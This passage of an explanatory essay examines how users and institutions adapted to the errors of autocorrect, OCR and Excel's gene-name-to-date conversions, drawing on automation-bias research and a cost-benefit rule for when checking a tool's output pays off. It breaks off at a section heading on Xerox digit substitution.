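# How people and institutions adapted to the errors of autocorrect, OCR, speech recognition, satellite navigation and expert systems

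## What an error profile is, and when checking a tool is worth the effort

Autocorrect, optical character recognition, speech recognition, satellite navigation and expert systems are computer tools that took over small judgments from people, such as which word a typist meant or which road a driver should take. All five make mistakes, but people used them anyway. Typists, postal services, drivers, doctors and the firms that built the tools had to find ways to live with the mistakes, some of which took decades to develop. Their experience is relevant to language models, which are trained to continue text and answer questions by generating it. These models also make mistakes, sometimes by inventing facts and sources.

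In brief, the five tools do the following:

- Autocorrect replaces a mistyped word as the user types; office workers met it in word processors in the early 1990s, and most other people on the touchscreen phones of the late 2000s.
- Optical character recognition (OCR) turns an image of writing into machine-readable text; post offices sorted mail with it from the 1960s, and home users got it with cheap desktop scanners in the 1990s.
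- Speech recognition turns spoken words into text or commands; dictation programs and telephone menus brought it to the public in the 1990s, and phone assistants followed in the 2010s.
- Satellite navigation works out a vehicle's position from satellite signals and gives directions; ordinary drivers bought it in large numbers from the early 2000s.
- An expert system reaches conclusions by applying rules that its builders drew out of human specialists; companies and hospitals tried such systems in the 1980s, and the general public seldom dealt with one directly.

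### Five properties of an error profile

An error profile describes how often a tool errs, on which inputs, how visible the errors are, how serious their consequences are, and how easily someone can repair them. It is a fuller description than a single accuracy figure, which is a poor guide to any of these tools.

An error rate can seem low or high depending on the unit counted. A dictation program that gets 95% of words right will make an average of one error in every twenty-word sentence. Errors also cluster in certain kinds of material. Dictation software has more trouble with surnames than with common verbs, and OCR has more trouble with handwriting than with clean print, so a person who knows where errors are likely can check those places and skip the rest.

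Errors also vary widely in how visible they are. Someone proofreading a scanned page will notice "tbe" but will probably miss a 6 that should have been an 8, because the result is still a plausible number. An error that looks exactly like correct output is called a silent error. If a tool garbles one word in twenty so badly that readers fix every one, none of its errors remain in the text. A tool that swaps one digit in five hundred for another has a much higher accuracy rate, but nearly all of its errors remain.

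How much harm an error does depends more on the use than on the tool. A misheard word is a nuisance in a shopping list but dangerous in a prescription. How easy an error is to fix depends a lot on when someone catches it. Retyping a word takes a second, but a wrong name in a database gets harder to correct each time someone copies it.

### Reliance, over-reliance and automation bias

The terms for how people deal with fallible tools come from research on cockpits and control rooms. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished use of automation from misuse, disuse and abuse. Use is the operator's choice to switch automation on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, which leads to monitoring lapses and biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting it. Designers and managers commit abuse when they automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance, leaving the operator with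 whatever tasks the machine doesn't do.

They found that false alarms are a common cause of disuse, often because designers ignored how rare the condition being detected is. Suppose a fault occurs in one reading out of a thousand, and an alarm catches every fault but also sounds on 1% of healthy readings. The operator will then hear about ten false alarms for each true one. An operator who ignores an alarm will be right about ten times out of eleven, but missing the real fault would be disastrous.

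Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), separated trust from reliance. Trust is an attitude, roughly the expectation that something will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose, while reliance is a behaviour. An operator may trust a machine fully and still not use it because switching it on takes longer than doing the job by hand. Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do, whereas overtrust exceeds the machine's capabilities and distrust falls short of them. Their example of overtrust is the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of distrust is paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

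Lee and See added two refinements that matter for tools whose errors cluster. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability. When resolution is poor, a large drop in what the tool can do produces only a small drop in trust. Specificity is how far a person's trust is tied to a particular function or moment rather than to the system as a whole. A driver who trusts satellite navigation on motorways but doubts it on farm tracks has highly specific trust, while one who simply thinks the device is "pretty good" does not, even if that judgment is fair on average.

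Calibrated reliance means relying on a tool where it is dependable and checking it where it is not. Over-reliance is accepting an output that the user should have checked or rejected. Under-reliance is rejecting or avoiding a tool where it would have done better than the alternative. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) gives an example of under-reliance. Participants in one arm of an experiment followed an AI's recommendations 4.5 percentage points less often, and their scores fell. The size of the fall suggests that they were replacing advice they knew to be 85% accurate with their own answers, which were right about 25% of the time.

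The definition of over-reliance depends on how much people "should" rely on a system, and experimenters often avoid that question by counting mistakes. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) records over-reliance whenever a person fails to correct a wrong prediction, and under-reliance whenever a person fails to accept a right one. This is convenient in a laboratory, but it judges the decision by its outcome. Someone who decides that text messages are not worth proofreading will occasionally let a wrong word through, and each one would count as over-reliance even though the decision may have been sound. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023) argues more generally that nobody can judge whether people rely too much on a system without first defining how much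 checking would be optimal. More checking is not always better, and people often make the combined result worse when they interfere with automation to try to improve it.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output despite contrary evidence, or to miss what the tool failed to flag. Early evidence of both forms came from aviation. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, find that the bias persists with newer AI tools, including in medical diagnosis, and that its strength appears to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable for the result. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, lists false legal accusations and deaths among the harms caused by the bias. Qadir and Mumtaz (2026), in *The Psychology of Learning from Machines*, pair automation bias with its opposite, algorithm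 aversion, in which people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than they would in a human who made the same mistake.

### The checking rule

How much checking is optimal has a simple answer in the simplest case. Let p be the chance that an output contains an error, d the chance that a check catches the error, L the loss if the error passes, and c the cost of checking. A user who does not check expects to lose p × L. A user who checks pays c for certain and still loses L whenever there is an error and the check misses it, which comes to c + p × (1 − d) × L. The second figure is smaller than the first exactly when

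p × d × L > c.

Suppose that OCR software makes an error on 2% of the invoices it reads (p = 0.02), that looking at the original catches four errors in five (d = 0.8), that an uncaught error costs £200 (L), and that each look takes £1 of a clerk's time. Checking an invoice then prevents an expected loss of p × d × L, or £3.20, which is more than three times the cost of the check, so the clerk should check. Doing so lowers the expected cost per invoice from £4 to £1.80, made up of £1 for the check and 80p for the errors it misses.

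For a text message with the same p and d, if an uncaught error causes embarrassment worth 10 pence and rereading takes attention worth 1 pence, p × d × L is 0.16 pence. Rereading then costs about six times what it saves, so the sender should skip it. It would be worthwhile only if more than one message in eight contained an error, whereas the break-even point for the invoice is one in 160, even though the tool is equally accurate in both cases.

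Factories have used a version of this rule for decades. The American statistician W. Edwards Deming set it out in his book *Out of the Crisis* as the all-or-none rule for parts arriving from a supplier, and SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) works through two of his examples. If k1 is the cost of inspecting a part and k2 the cost of repairing a finished product that contains a bad one, a factory should inspect every part when the defective fraction is above k1/k2, and none when it is below. This is the checking rule with d = 1, where the test catches every defect. One television maker was testing every integrated circuit at $0.30 each. A bad circuit cost $30 to fix later, so the break-even fraction was 1 in 100, but only 15 circuits in 100,000 were defective. Testing lost the company almost 30 cents a circuit, or nearly $18 on a set with 60 of them. A department store,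 however, should have checked every transaction, because a check cost $0.25, a mistake cost $500 to correct later, and one transaction in a thousand was wrong, twice the break-even rate.

Deming's rule holds only while the defective fraction is stable, so the factory has to keep sampling a few parts to check that it still is. The same condition applies to software. A user who stops checking altogether saves c every time but no longer learns what p is.

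The "all or none" rule holds only when every item carries the same risk. Suppose an uncaught invoice error costs £50 instead of £200. At an average error rate of 2%, a check saves 80p and costs £1, so it isn't worth doing. But suppose one invoice in ten is handwritten, and the software gets 11% of those wrong and 1% of the printed ones, which gives the same 2% overall. Checking a handwritten invoice then saves £4.40, while checking a printed one saves 40p. Over a hundred invoices, the expected cost of errors and checks together is £100 if none are checked, £120 if all are, and £66 if only the ten handwritten ones are, so it is better here to know where the errors cluster than to check everything.

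Less visible errors lower d, which can make a check not worth doing. If the errors on the £200 invoice are wrong digits, and a clerk's look catches only one in five, the check saves 80p and costs £1. The clerk should stop doing it, even though the tool errs as often as before and each error does the same damage. The clerk needs a better check, such as adding up the line items, or a different tool. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) describes an earlier study in which 22 professional analysts checked analyses that an AI had produced. They first asked what the tool had done, and turned to whether the results made sense once something looked off. That order saves effort when errors are visible, but with a silent error nothing looks off, so the second check may never happen.

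If fixing a caught error still means a loss of r, the rule changes slightly, and the check is worth doing when p × d × (L − r) exceeds c. The value of c differs between people who use the same tool. *Alignment Debt* (2025) lists what makes an AI's answer harder to verify in poorer places: intermittent connections, expensive mobile data, few local reference sources, and journals behind paywalls. A check that is worth doing in a university library may not be worth doing there, and a person who skips it still faces the full expected loss.

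The rule is a standard for judging decisions, but there is some evidence that people lean toward following it. In five experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, a total of 731 participants looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Over-reliance fell when the AI's explanation was easier to check and when a correct answer paid more. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check suggested values for greenhouse gas emissions against tables in company reports. Participants corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction meant extra work, which amounts to a rise in r, but a bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. The evidence that effort matters is therefore stronger than the evidence that stakes do, at least for stakes as small as an experimenter can offer.

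Beck and colleagues also found that attitudes to AI predicted performance better than demographic factors did, with sceptics catching more errors. The rule has no term for attitude, but attitude probably affects the value people use for p, since they can act only on the error rate they believe in. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) had already named misjudging the value of the automated and manual options, and not noticing that there was a choice, as causes of both misuse and disuse.

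### Four places where adaptation happens

When a tool makes errors, people can change their own habits, the tool's interface, an institution's rules, or the things in the world that the tool reads. Each change affects different terms of the rule.

Users' habits determine which parts of an output they check. A doctor who dictates letters and rereads only the drug names and doses has, in effect, found where the errors cluster and checks there. Such habits depend on a fairly accurate idea of the error rate, which users pick up most easily when they have ground-truth feedback, meaning they find out soon after using an output whether it was right.

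Designers can make a check easier or more effective. Underlining doubtful words or showing the scanned image beside the text lowers c and raises d, and an undo key lowers r. A reject option passes uncertain cases to a person, which keeps the worst of the error cluster out of the tool's output.

An institution can decide for everyone when to check, for instance by requiring a second person to compare every payment above a certain sum with the original document. It can also shift L. If an employer or a court penalises whoever passed on the error, the loss falls on the person who could have checked, and a check that was not worth that person's time becomes worthwhile. Bengio and colleagues list greater accountability among the proposed remedies for automation bias, along with "reliance drills", in which an organisation tests whether its staff rely too heavily on an AI system. A rule that someone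 must watch a machine all day satisfies an auditor, but if the operator's attention drifts, d is close to zero, a situation that Parasuraman and Riley called abuse.

The last option is to leave the tool alone and change what it is used on. Forms with one box per letter make handwriting easier for OCR. Geneticists renamed genes that spreadsheets kept turning into dates, and British councils have put up signs telling lorry drivers not to follow their satellite navigation down narrow lanes. These changes lower p for every user, including those who never check anything, but part of the work and expense falls on people who may never have used the tool.

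## Autocorrect and spell-checking

A spelling checker looks up each word in a dictionary and marks the ones it does not find. Autocorrect also replaces them, usually when the typist presses the space bar. Its mistakes are frequent but mostly minor, and people have had more than thirty years to get used to them.

### How a program guesses the intended word

The standard method dates from around 1990. Kernighan, Church and Gale (1990), in *A Spelling Correction Program Based on a Noisy Channel Model*, described a program that ranked possible replacements for words a spelling checker had rejected. Together, the checker and the program work in three steps:

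1. The checker looks up each typed word in its dictionary and treats a missing word as an error.
2. The program lists every dictionary word one edit away from the typed word. An edit inserts, deletes or substitutes one letter, or swaps two neighbouring letters. The edit distance between two words is the smallest number of edits that turns one into the other.
3. For each candidate c, the program multiplies P(c), the frequency of that word in ordinary text, by P(typed | c), the chance that someone who meant c would type what is on the screen. The candidate with the highest product wins.

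Engineers call this the noisy-channel model. It assumes that the typist knows the right word and that the keyboard garbles it, like a bad telephone line. The multiplication comes from Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of candidate c, given the typed word, as P(c) × P(typed | c) / P(typed). The program can ignore P(typed) because it is the same for every candidate.

Kernighan and colleagues used Associated Press newswire, which contained about two thousand typos a month, to estimate how common each word is and how often typists make each slip. They got the word frequencies by counting. For the slips, they first assumed that all were equally likely and ran their spelling corrector on the typos. They then counted the slips implied by its corrections and ran it again with those counts.

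Their worked example is the typo "acress". Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Spelling Correction and the Noisy Channel*, repeat the sum with word frequencies from a 404-million-word collection of American English. Three candidates matter:

| Candidate | Slip | P(typed \| c), per million | P(c), per million | Product, per billion | Share | Share with newswire frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
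| across | e typed for o | 9.3 | 299 | 2.8 | 37% | 18% |
| actress | t left out | 117 | 23.1 | 2.7 | 35% | 37% |
| acres | extra s | 66.3 | 31.8 | 2.1 | 28% | 45% |

The writer meant "actress", since the sentence went on "whose combination of sass and glamour". Both versions of the calculation give the wrong word, and their answers differ because "acres" is about twice as common in the newswire as in the larger collection. Neither version uses the surrounding words. Jurafsky and Martin show that "whose" is about 170 times as likely to follow "actress" as to follow "across", so taking the next word into account gives the right answer.

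Kernighan and colleagues tested their program on 564 rejected words that each had exactly two candidates. For 332 of them, at least two of three human judges agreed on one of the candidates, and the program made the same choice 87% of the time. It scored 80% without the word frequencies and 77% without the probabilities of different typing slips. The judges did better, at 97% to 99%, but they could see a line or two of context and were very reluctant to choose without it. In almost a fifth of their votes on the full set, they said the rejected word was not an error.

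### Names, rare words and mistakes that are real words

The method assumes that the intended word is in the dictionary. A surname often isn't, and then any correction the program picks will be wrong. Jurafsky and Martin cite a study in which a 100,000-word dictionary contained only 73% of the distinct words in a set of web searches. A bigger dictionary helps, but it also contains more rare words that look like misspellings of common ones.

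Mistakes that happen to spell a real word, such as "minuets" in "fifteen minuets", are harder to catch because they pass the dictionary check and don't get underlined. Jurafsky and Martin estimate that such mistakes make up between 25% and 40% of all spelling errors.

To catch typos that happen to spell real words, a program has to question words that are in the dictionary, which puts correct but rare words at risk. Jurafsky and Martin give the example "two of thew", where "thew" is an old word for muscular strength. If one word in twenty is a typo, "the" is about 35 times as likely as "thew" to be the intended word. But if a careful typist makes only one typo in a thousand words, and each kind of typo becomes rarer in proportion, the odds for "the" fall about fifty-fold and "thew" becomes slightly more likely. A corrector set up for careless typing will therefore wrongly change some of a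 careful typist's unusual words.

Modern programs reduce the damage by changing a word only if the best candidate scores higher than the typed word by a set margin. Some only underline doubtful cases, which is a mild form of the reject option.

### Cupertino and Word's lists

The best-known failure began with a correctly spelled word. Microsoft Word's dictionary once held "co-operation" only with its hyphen, according to Lewis-Kraus (2014), in *The Fasinatng... Fascinating History of Autocorrect*. Word therefore marked "cooperation" as wrong and suggested "Cupertino", the Californian city where Apple has its headquarters. Language Log's *Cupertinos in the spotlight* (2013) traces the name "Cupertino effect" to European Union translators who kept meeting the substitution, and dates its earliest known appearance in print to September 2000. The word also reached documents of the United Nations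 and NATO, according to Dictionary.com's *How Does Autocorrect Ducking Work, Anyway?*

"Cupertino" is four edits from "cooperation", whereas "co-operation" is only one, so Word evidently did not rank its suggestions the way Kernighan's program did. The failure was also partly human, since according to Lewis-Kraus, Word offered the change and a person accepted it. "Cupertino" is easy to spot in a sentence about relations between states, but it survived because nobody reread the sentence.

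Oxford University Press (2007) noted that spell-checkers by then no longer routinely made this swap, but others had taken its place. In October 2005 the *New York Times* printed Stephen Colbert's coinage "truthiness" as "trustiness", Word's first suggestion for it, in a review of his new television show. The editors missed the error, which is much harder to see than "Cupertino".

Dean Hachamovitch, a Microsoft employee, brought automatic replacement to Word in the early 1990s, as Lewis-Kraus describes. Word already had a glossary that expanded an abbreviation when the user pressed a key. Hachamovitch first used it to turn "teh" into "the" on a keystroke, then realised that the space bar could trigger the change, since a space follows almost every English word. His team worked from lists of common errors rather than probabilities.

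Autocorrect soon needed lists of exceptions, because a rule that turned "THis" into "This" would also have miscorrected "CDs". Hachamovitch's intern, Christopher Thorpe, compiled a list of words that Word should accept by gathering those that Microsoft employees had added to their custom dictionaries after the spell-checker wrongly flagged them.

Another list was titled "Words which should neither be flagged nor suggested". Thorpe recalled that it was partly inspired by a user named Bill Vignola, who complained to Bill Gates that Word kept changing his surname to "Vaginal". Goldman Sachs objected to being changed to "Goddamn Sachs". Thorpe took the words that the dictionary marked as vulgar and added some anatomical terms, which produced a list of several hundred entries. The list makes sense under the checking rule, since an obscene suggestion in a business letter does far more harm than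 an uncorrected typo.

Apple has a much longer list of the same kind. Researchers found it in 2026, and it may contain as many as 100,000 entries that the iPhone keyboard will not complete, according to TechRadar's *'A very light-touch form of censorship'*. Klawans (2026) reported in *Apple has a hidden ‘gray list’ of words it won’t autocomplete* that the entries include political phrases such as "Sleepy Joe" and "Dictator Trump".

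### Typing on glass

Autocorrect was a convenience on desktop computers, but the iPhone could hardly have worked without it, because its on-screen keys were smaller than a fingertip and had no edges to feel. Ken Kocienda, who wrote the correction software for the first model, recalls in *I Invented the iPhone's Autocorrect. Sorry About That, and You're Welcome* (2018) that when work began in late 2005, the team did not know whether typing on a small sheet of glass was feasible.

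Kocienda's code used the most common words, their relative frequencies, and the errors people were most likely to make on a touchscreen, many of which come from hitting an adjacent key. He says a good corrector should recover "bacon" from "havom", which is three edits away, so a program that checks only words one edit away would miss it. "Bacon" is a plausible guess on a phone because h, v and m are next to b, c and n.

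Without autocorrect, phone users could type accurately only by typing much more slowly. When the journalist Joanna Stern examined the iPhone keyboard in 2022, she saw within minutes how much the software was correcting typists' mistakes, according to iDrop News' *Inventor of the iPhone’s Autocorrect Feature Explains How It Works*. Most users barely notice the successful corrections but remember the bad ones, so autocorrect probably has a worse reputation than its error rate justifies.

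### What typists and readers learned to do

Designers made bad corrections easy to see and reverse. The iPhone underlines a word it has changed, as Fortune (2016) described, and lets the typist restore the original. Apple also applied for a patent on showing the recipient which words the software had altered, which would have let the reader do some of the checking. The suggestion bar above the keys shows a few candidates before the typist commits to one, a shorter version of the ranked list that Kernighan's program produced. Kernighan and colleagues report that Doug McIlroy, who wrote the Unix spelling checker, thought a long list of mostly implausible corrections would distract people more than it helped.

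Personal dictionaries deal with names and private vocabulary. The iPhone's dictionary looks for unfamiliar words that the user has typed three times, according to *Autocorrect Explained* (2022). Phones can also learn names from the address book, so one tip in *Why Your iPhone Adds Annoying Typos While Fixing Others* (2022), an online discussion of Stern's findings, is to save favourite swear words as contacts. A user in the same discussion resorted to tapping out "Elena" letter by letter because his phone kept changing it to "Ellen", even after he had added "Elena" to its dictionary.

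Other people gave up on correction. A Swedish reader of Language Hat's *The History of Autocorrect* worked for a company whose copies of Word came set to English. Word capitalised the Swedish preposition "i", one of the most common words in the language, every time he typed it. He switched off all checking, at work and at home, and lost the useful corrections along with the bad ones. His case is a small example of disuse caused by false alarms. Another reader pointed out that he could have set the language to Swedish instead.

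Meanwhile, people began to joke about the errors. *Why does auto-correct still stink?* (Roberts, 2012) mentions DamnYouAutoCorrect.com, a website that collected mangled text messages. Many of these are probably invented. Language Log's commenters suspected this, and Kocienda remarks that the funnier the story, the less likely it is to be true. The jokes are therefore a poor guide to which errors are common, but people who had never thought about spelling software did learn from them that an odd word in a message might not be the sender's choice.

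Readers learned to allow for autocorrect's errors. Lewis-Kraus connects this with what philosophers call the principle of charity, under which a listener assumes that an utterance makes sense. A friend who reads "peanut gutter" works out that the sender meant "peanut butter". If the meaning is still unclear, the sender follows up with "damn autocorrect!", which TechCentral described in 2023 as the usual response.

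People don't always excuse autocorrect errors. A columnist in the NZ Herald complained that a mangled name makes the sender look disrespectful, and that nobody believes people who blame autocorrect. In 2012 police in Hall County, Georgia, locked down a group of schools for two hours after someone received a text reading "gunman be at west hall today". Autocorrect had changed the sender's "gunna" to "gunman", but nobody could safely assume that the message was a typo.

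Readers are less forgiving of errors in formal writing, so it needs more proofreading. In 2007 a newspaper editor asked Poynter, a journalism institute, for a list of typos that spell-check does not catch (Poynter, 2007). His examples included "public meeting" typed as "pubic meeting" and "faculty person", which nearly went to press as "faulty person". He wanted writers and copy editors to read those words with extra caution.

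### Did the checker make good writers careless?

Dennis Galletta, a professor of information systems at the University of Pittsburgh, and his colleagues asked in 2005 whether spell-checking software needs a warning label. They gave 65 students a business letter to edit in Word 2003. For 37 of them the spelling and grammar checker was on, and for 28 it was off. The letter contained fifteen planted items:

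- five errors that Word flagged correctly;
- five errors that Word missed, such as "role-out" for "roll-out";
- five correct passages that Word flagged as wrong.

The researchers divided the students at the median of their verbal scores on admissions tests. Word's checker helped both groups with the errors it flagged correctly, and the weaker writers caught up with the stronger ones on these. False flags hurt both groups about equally, because students changed passages that had been correct. Without the checker, the stronger writers found far more of the errors that Word missed than the weaker writers did. With it, they left about twice as many of these errors uncorrected and lost their advantage. Even the stronger writers therefore showed both forms of automation bias, acting on false flags and overlooking errors that Word didn't flag.

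An earlier stage of the study involved 33 undergraduates. According to the San Mateo Daily Journal, the stronger writers left an average of 5 errors without the software and 16 with it, while the weaker writers left 12.3 and 17. The averages with the software exceed fifteen, so the counts must include more than the planted items.

These results don't show that people write better with the checker off. Word was wrong about ten of the fifteen items, and in an ordinary letter with ordinary typos, its help might well outweigh the harm. The groups were also small, and all the students edited the same letter. But these limits don't easily explain the result for the stronger writers, because the checker simply left the errors it missed without an underline. Students seem to have taken the missing underline as a sign that somebody had already checked the word.

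### When the algorithm changes

People also build habits around signals that designers think unimportant. In *The Spelling Check is Complete* (2006), a Microsoft designer recalled that a team working on Office had removed the message of that name because users could only click OK. Complaints began within hours because people who had always waited for the message thought the program had frozen, and Microsoft put it back.

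In 2023, Apple's iOS 17 introduced a new autocorrect built on a transformer, the type of language model behind today's chatbots, in a version small enough to run on the phone. In noisy-channel terms, this model estimates P(c) much better because it takes the surrounding words into account. Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, promised that the keyboard would learn the swear word it had always changed to "ducking". Prakash (2023) credited the fix to AI in *A ‘ducking’ annoying iPhone autocorrect issue is finally getting fixed*.

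Using context also changes when a program can make a correction. In the "acress" example, the decisive word, "whose", comes after the typo, so a program that uses it must go back and change a word the typist has already finished. iPhone users were complaining about this before iOS 17. In *iOS 13 Autocorrect Is Drunk*, one user says that his phone often changes a word well after he has typed it. A typist who has learned to check each word before moving on will miss such a change.

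A larger wave of complaints followed Apple's release of iOS 26 in September 2025. *For duck's sake Why autocorrect has been playing havoc with iPhones* (Down, 2025), in the *Guardian*, reported that hundreds of people had described similar trouble online, such as "come" turning into "coke" and "winter" into "w Inter". A video that appeared to show the keyboard changing "thumb" to "thjmb" had more than nine million views.

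The language model may not have been to blame. "Thjmb" is not a word, and a program that picks the most likely word should never produce it. A separate bug dropped letters when people typed quickly, which gave the corrector worse input. Apple fixed part of the problem in iOS 26.4 in March 2026, but a month later Stern was still asking for a proper fix in *Fix iPhone Autocoreet Pleaese* (2026). She noticed that the people she was texting with sent quick corrections after their phones had mangled a message. Complaints also predate the new model. *Posts Tagged "Auto-Correction"*, an index on the software developer Michael Tsai's blog, lists posts about autocorrect in iOS 15, 17, 18 and 26.

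It is hard to say whether the new algorithm undid people's habits, because the evidence consists of complaints. A count of errors before and after the change would be much better. The general habits seem to have survived, since people still notice a mangled message, correct it and blame the phone. Knowledge of a particular keyboard is more easily lost. A user of iOS 13 felt that he had to "re-teach" his phone after the update, and another iPhone owner resets his keyboard dictionary twice a year without knowing whether it helps. In November 2026, *These Are The 5 Most Annoying Things About iOS 27* (Adorno, 2026) included an "ever-learning keyboard" in its list.

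## Silent substitutions: gene names in Excel and digits in Xerox scans

Microsoft Excel turned gene names into dates, and Xerox scanners replaced printed digits with different ones. People passed the results on for years because they looked like ordinary tables and pages. Bad autocorrections are usually easier to catch early because they appear in front of the person who typed the word.

### How a gene name becomes a date

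Excel infers a cell's data type from the characters a user enters. According to an article in The Conversation, "=8/2" produces 4, "8/2" becomes a date, and a phone number that starts with a zero loses the zero. This is useful for accounts and calendars, but several human genes had short names that looked like dates. SEPT2, short for septin 2, became 2-Sep, and MARCH1 became 1-Mar.

The original name is lost because Excel stores a date as a count of days from the start of 1900. If someone typed SEPT2 in 2016, the cell would contain the number 42615, displayed as a date. Changing the cell's format back to text shows that number instead of the gene name. Excel also misreads codes with an E between digits as scientific notation. The identifier 2310009E13, from a Japanese collection of DNA clones, becomes 2.31E+13.

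Zeeberg, Riss and colleagues (2004) first described the problem in *Mistaken Identifiers*. They were testing two programs that look up genes, and some names kept coming back as "unknown". They traced the failures to Excel and listed 30 gene names that it turned into dates. More than 2,000 of the 60,770 identifiers in the Japanese collection were also at risk. One of the 30 was DEC1, a tumour suppressor that a cancer researcher's analysis could miss as a result. By November 2002 the error had reached LocusLink, a carefully curated public database, through a map that matched human genes with mouse genes.

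Zeeberg and colleagues published a short script for detecting the conversions and explained how to avoid them, for instance by telling Excel to treat a column as text when opening a file. But they warned that all these methods needed constant attention, and they hoped Microsoft would stop making conversion the default. *Gene name errors introduced by Excel* (2004), a mailing-list post, shared their findings with other bioinformaticians about five weeks after publication.

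### Two scans of the literature

Twelve years later, Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta (2016), in *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature*, measured how common the errors were. Papers in genetics often come with supplementary spreadsheets that other researchers reuse, and the team checked these files in four steps:

1. Their software downloaded the Excel files and converted every sheet to plain text.
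2. It examined the first 20 rows of each column and treated the column as a gene list if it found at least five known gene names.
3. It searched the whole column for entries in the form of a date or a number in scientific notation.
4. The researchers opened every flagged file to confirm the error.

"Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature" reported errors in 704 of the 3,597 papers that had gene lists, or 19.6%. Excel had converted 23,861 names. In 166 of the 987 affected files, readers could not work out the original names from the rest of the table. Some files had dates in the first few lines, which suggests that nobody had reviewed them properly. *BMC Bioinformatics*, the journal that published the 2004 warning, had errors in 13.8% of its papers with gene lists.

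Ziemann then repeated the exercise with a different team (Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues, 2021, *Gene name errors*). They expected the publicity in 2016 to have reduced the problem, but they found a higher rate.

| | Ziemann and colleagues | Abeysooriya and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Years of publication | 2005–2015 | 2014–2020 |
| Papers searched | 18 journals | open-access papers in the PubMed Central archive with a word beginning "genom" in the title or abstract |
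| Conversions detected | dates, scientific notation | the same, plus five-digit date numbers |
| Papers with Excel gene lists | 3,597 | 11,117 |
| Papers with errors | 704 (19.6%) | 3,436 (30.9%) |

The second scan covered different journals and detected an extra kind of error, the five-digit numbers that appear when someone reformats a converted cell. These accounted for 15.7% of a sample of affected files. Leaving them out would lower the rate from 30.9% to roughly 26%, so they explain less than half of the gap between the two scans. Most of the rest probably comes from the choice of papers, so the higher rate doesn't show that researchers became more careless.

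The yearly figures within the second scan are better evidence of a trend, because the method stayed the same. The share of papers with errors was 30.1% in 2014 and 31.4% in 2020, and stayed between 28% and 33% throughout. The researchers wrote in The Conversation that the problem was "actually getting worse", which is true of the number of affected papers. That number rose from 282 to 698 a year, but only because more papers came with gene lists. The publicity in 2016 seems to have had almost no effect on the rate.

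Some scientists argue that the errors do little harm, since they affect only about 30 of the genome's roughly 44,000 genes and are unlikely to overturn a study's conclusions. The researchers accept that this is usually true, but they ask what other errors reviewers miss if they can overlook a date in a list of genes.

The errors are also easy to find by sorting the column, because Excel treats dates as numbers and puts the converted names at the top. If about 31% of papers with gene lists contain an error and sorting nearly always reveals it, a one-minute check is worthwhile whenever an error would waste more than about three minutes of somebody's time. Researchers who skipped the check were probably not making this comparison. *The importance of being the HGNC* explains that people often had lists of tens of thousands of genes and no idea that Excel was changing them. In terms of the checking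 rule, they took p to be zero. Much of the loss also fell on whoever reused the file later.

### New names and a new switch

The HUGO Gene Nomenclature Committee (HGNC), which approves the names of human genes, first asked people to change their Excel settings. According to HGNC's *Summer newsletter 2020*, it realised that it "could not possibly reach everybody" who listed genes in Excel. It then worked with a project on genetic medicine, saw how large the problem was in clinical settings, and decided to rename the genes.

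Renaming genes was awkward for the committee, which had recently made stable names a priority, especially for genes linked to disease. Researchers who published on the genes had mixed views, and the committee consulted them several times before making the changes during 2019. It renamed 27 genes. For example, SEPT1 became SEPTIN1, MARCH1 became MARCHF1, MARC1 became MTARC1 and DEC1 became DELEC1. When the committee published guidelines mentioning the changes in 2020, some scientists were thrilled, while others asked whether it was an April Fools' joke.

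The new names protect even people who have never heard of the problem, but only for the genes that were renamed. Abeysooriya and colleagues loaded the gene names of many other organisms into Excel and found that 1,544 of them, from 104 kinds of organism, became dates. The conversions also depend on the software's language setting. They found AGO2 converted to August, probably by a copy of Excel set to Italian, Spanish or Portuguese, and TAMM41 converted to January, which is *tammikuu* in Finnish.

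Switching to another spreadsheet program did not reliably solve the problem either. In 2016 Ziemann and colleagues reported that Google Sheets did not convert gene names, but that LibreOffice, a free alternative to Excel, had no way to turn off date conversion permanently. When Abeysooriya and colleagues tested the programs in 2021, Google Sheets converted the names and LibreOffice did not.

In October 2023, nineteen years after Zeeberg and colleagues had asked for a change, Microsoft made a setting to turn off the conversions generally available (MyBroadband, *Microsoft adds Excel setting to fix scientific data mess-up*, 2023). Fifadra's announcement for the company, *Control data conversions in Excel for Windows and Mac*, explains that users can turn off date conversion and scientific notation separately. Excel can also warn them before converting data in a text file and let them open the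 file once without the conversion. But conversion stays on until the user turns it off, so people who don't know about the problem get no protection from it. The setting also has no effect while a macro is running.

It is still unclear how much the new names and the switch have helped. The 2021 scan ended too early to test either, since new gene names take months or years to appear in papers. *Gene Updater*, a paper about a tool that repairs converted names, found date errors in 28 (34.6%) of 81 files from June 2022 that contained gene names. The sample is small and comes from selected journals, and the percentage is of files, not papers. The tool could not repair some of the files because "Mar-01" could stand for either MARCH1 or MARC1. No comparable survey appears to cover 2024 to 2026.

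Researchers still use spreadsheets. *Unlocking the potential of PubMed Central supplementary data files* found that Excel files held more than 87% of the database accession numbers in supplementary data from 2022 and 2023. Unwanted conversions also still happen outside genetics. In *Prevalence and Patterns of Self-Reported Proton Pump Inhibitor Use*, a Turkish medical survey published in 2026, a spreadsheet had turned eleven answers into dates. For example, a patient who chose options 1, 3 and 4 had the entry "1.3.4", which became 1 March 2004. The researchers could recover the answers because the options were always in ascending order, and they confirmed all eleven against the paper questionnaires.

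### How a 6 becomes an 8

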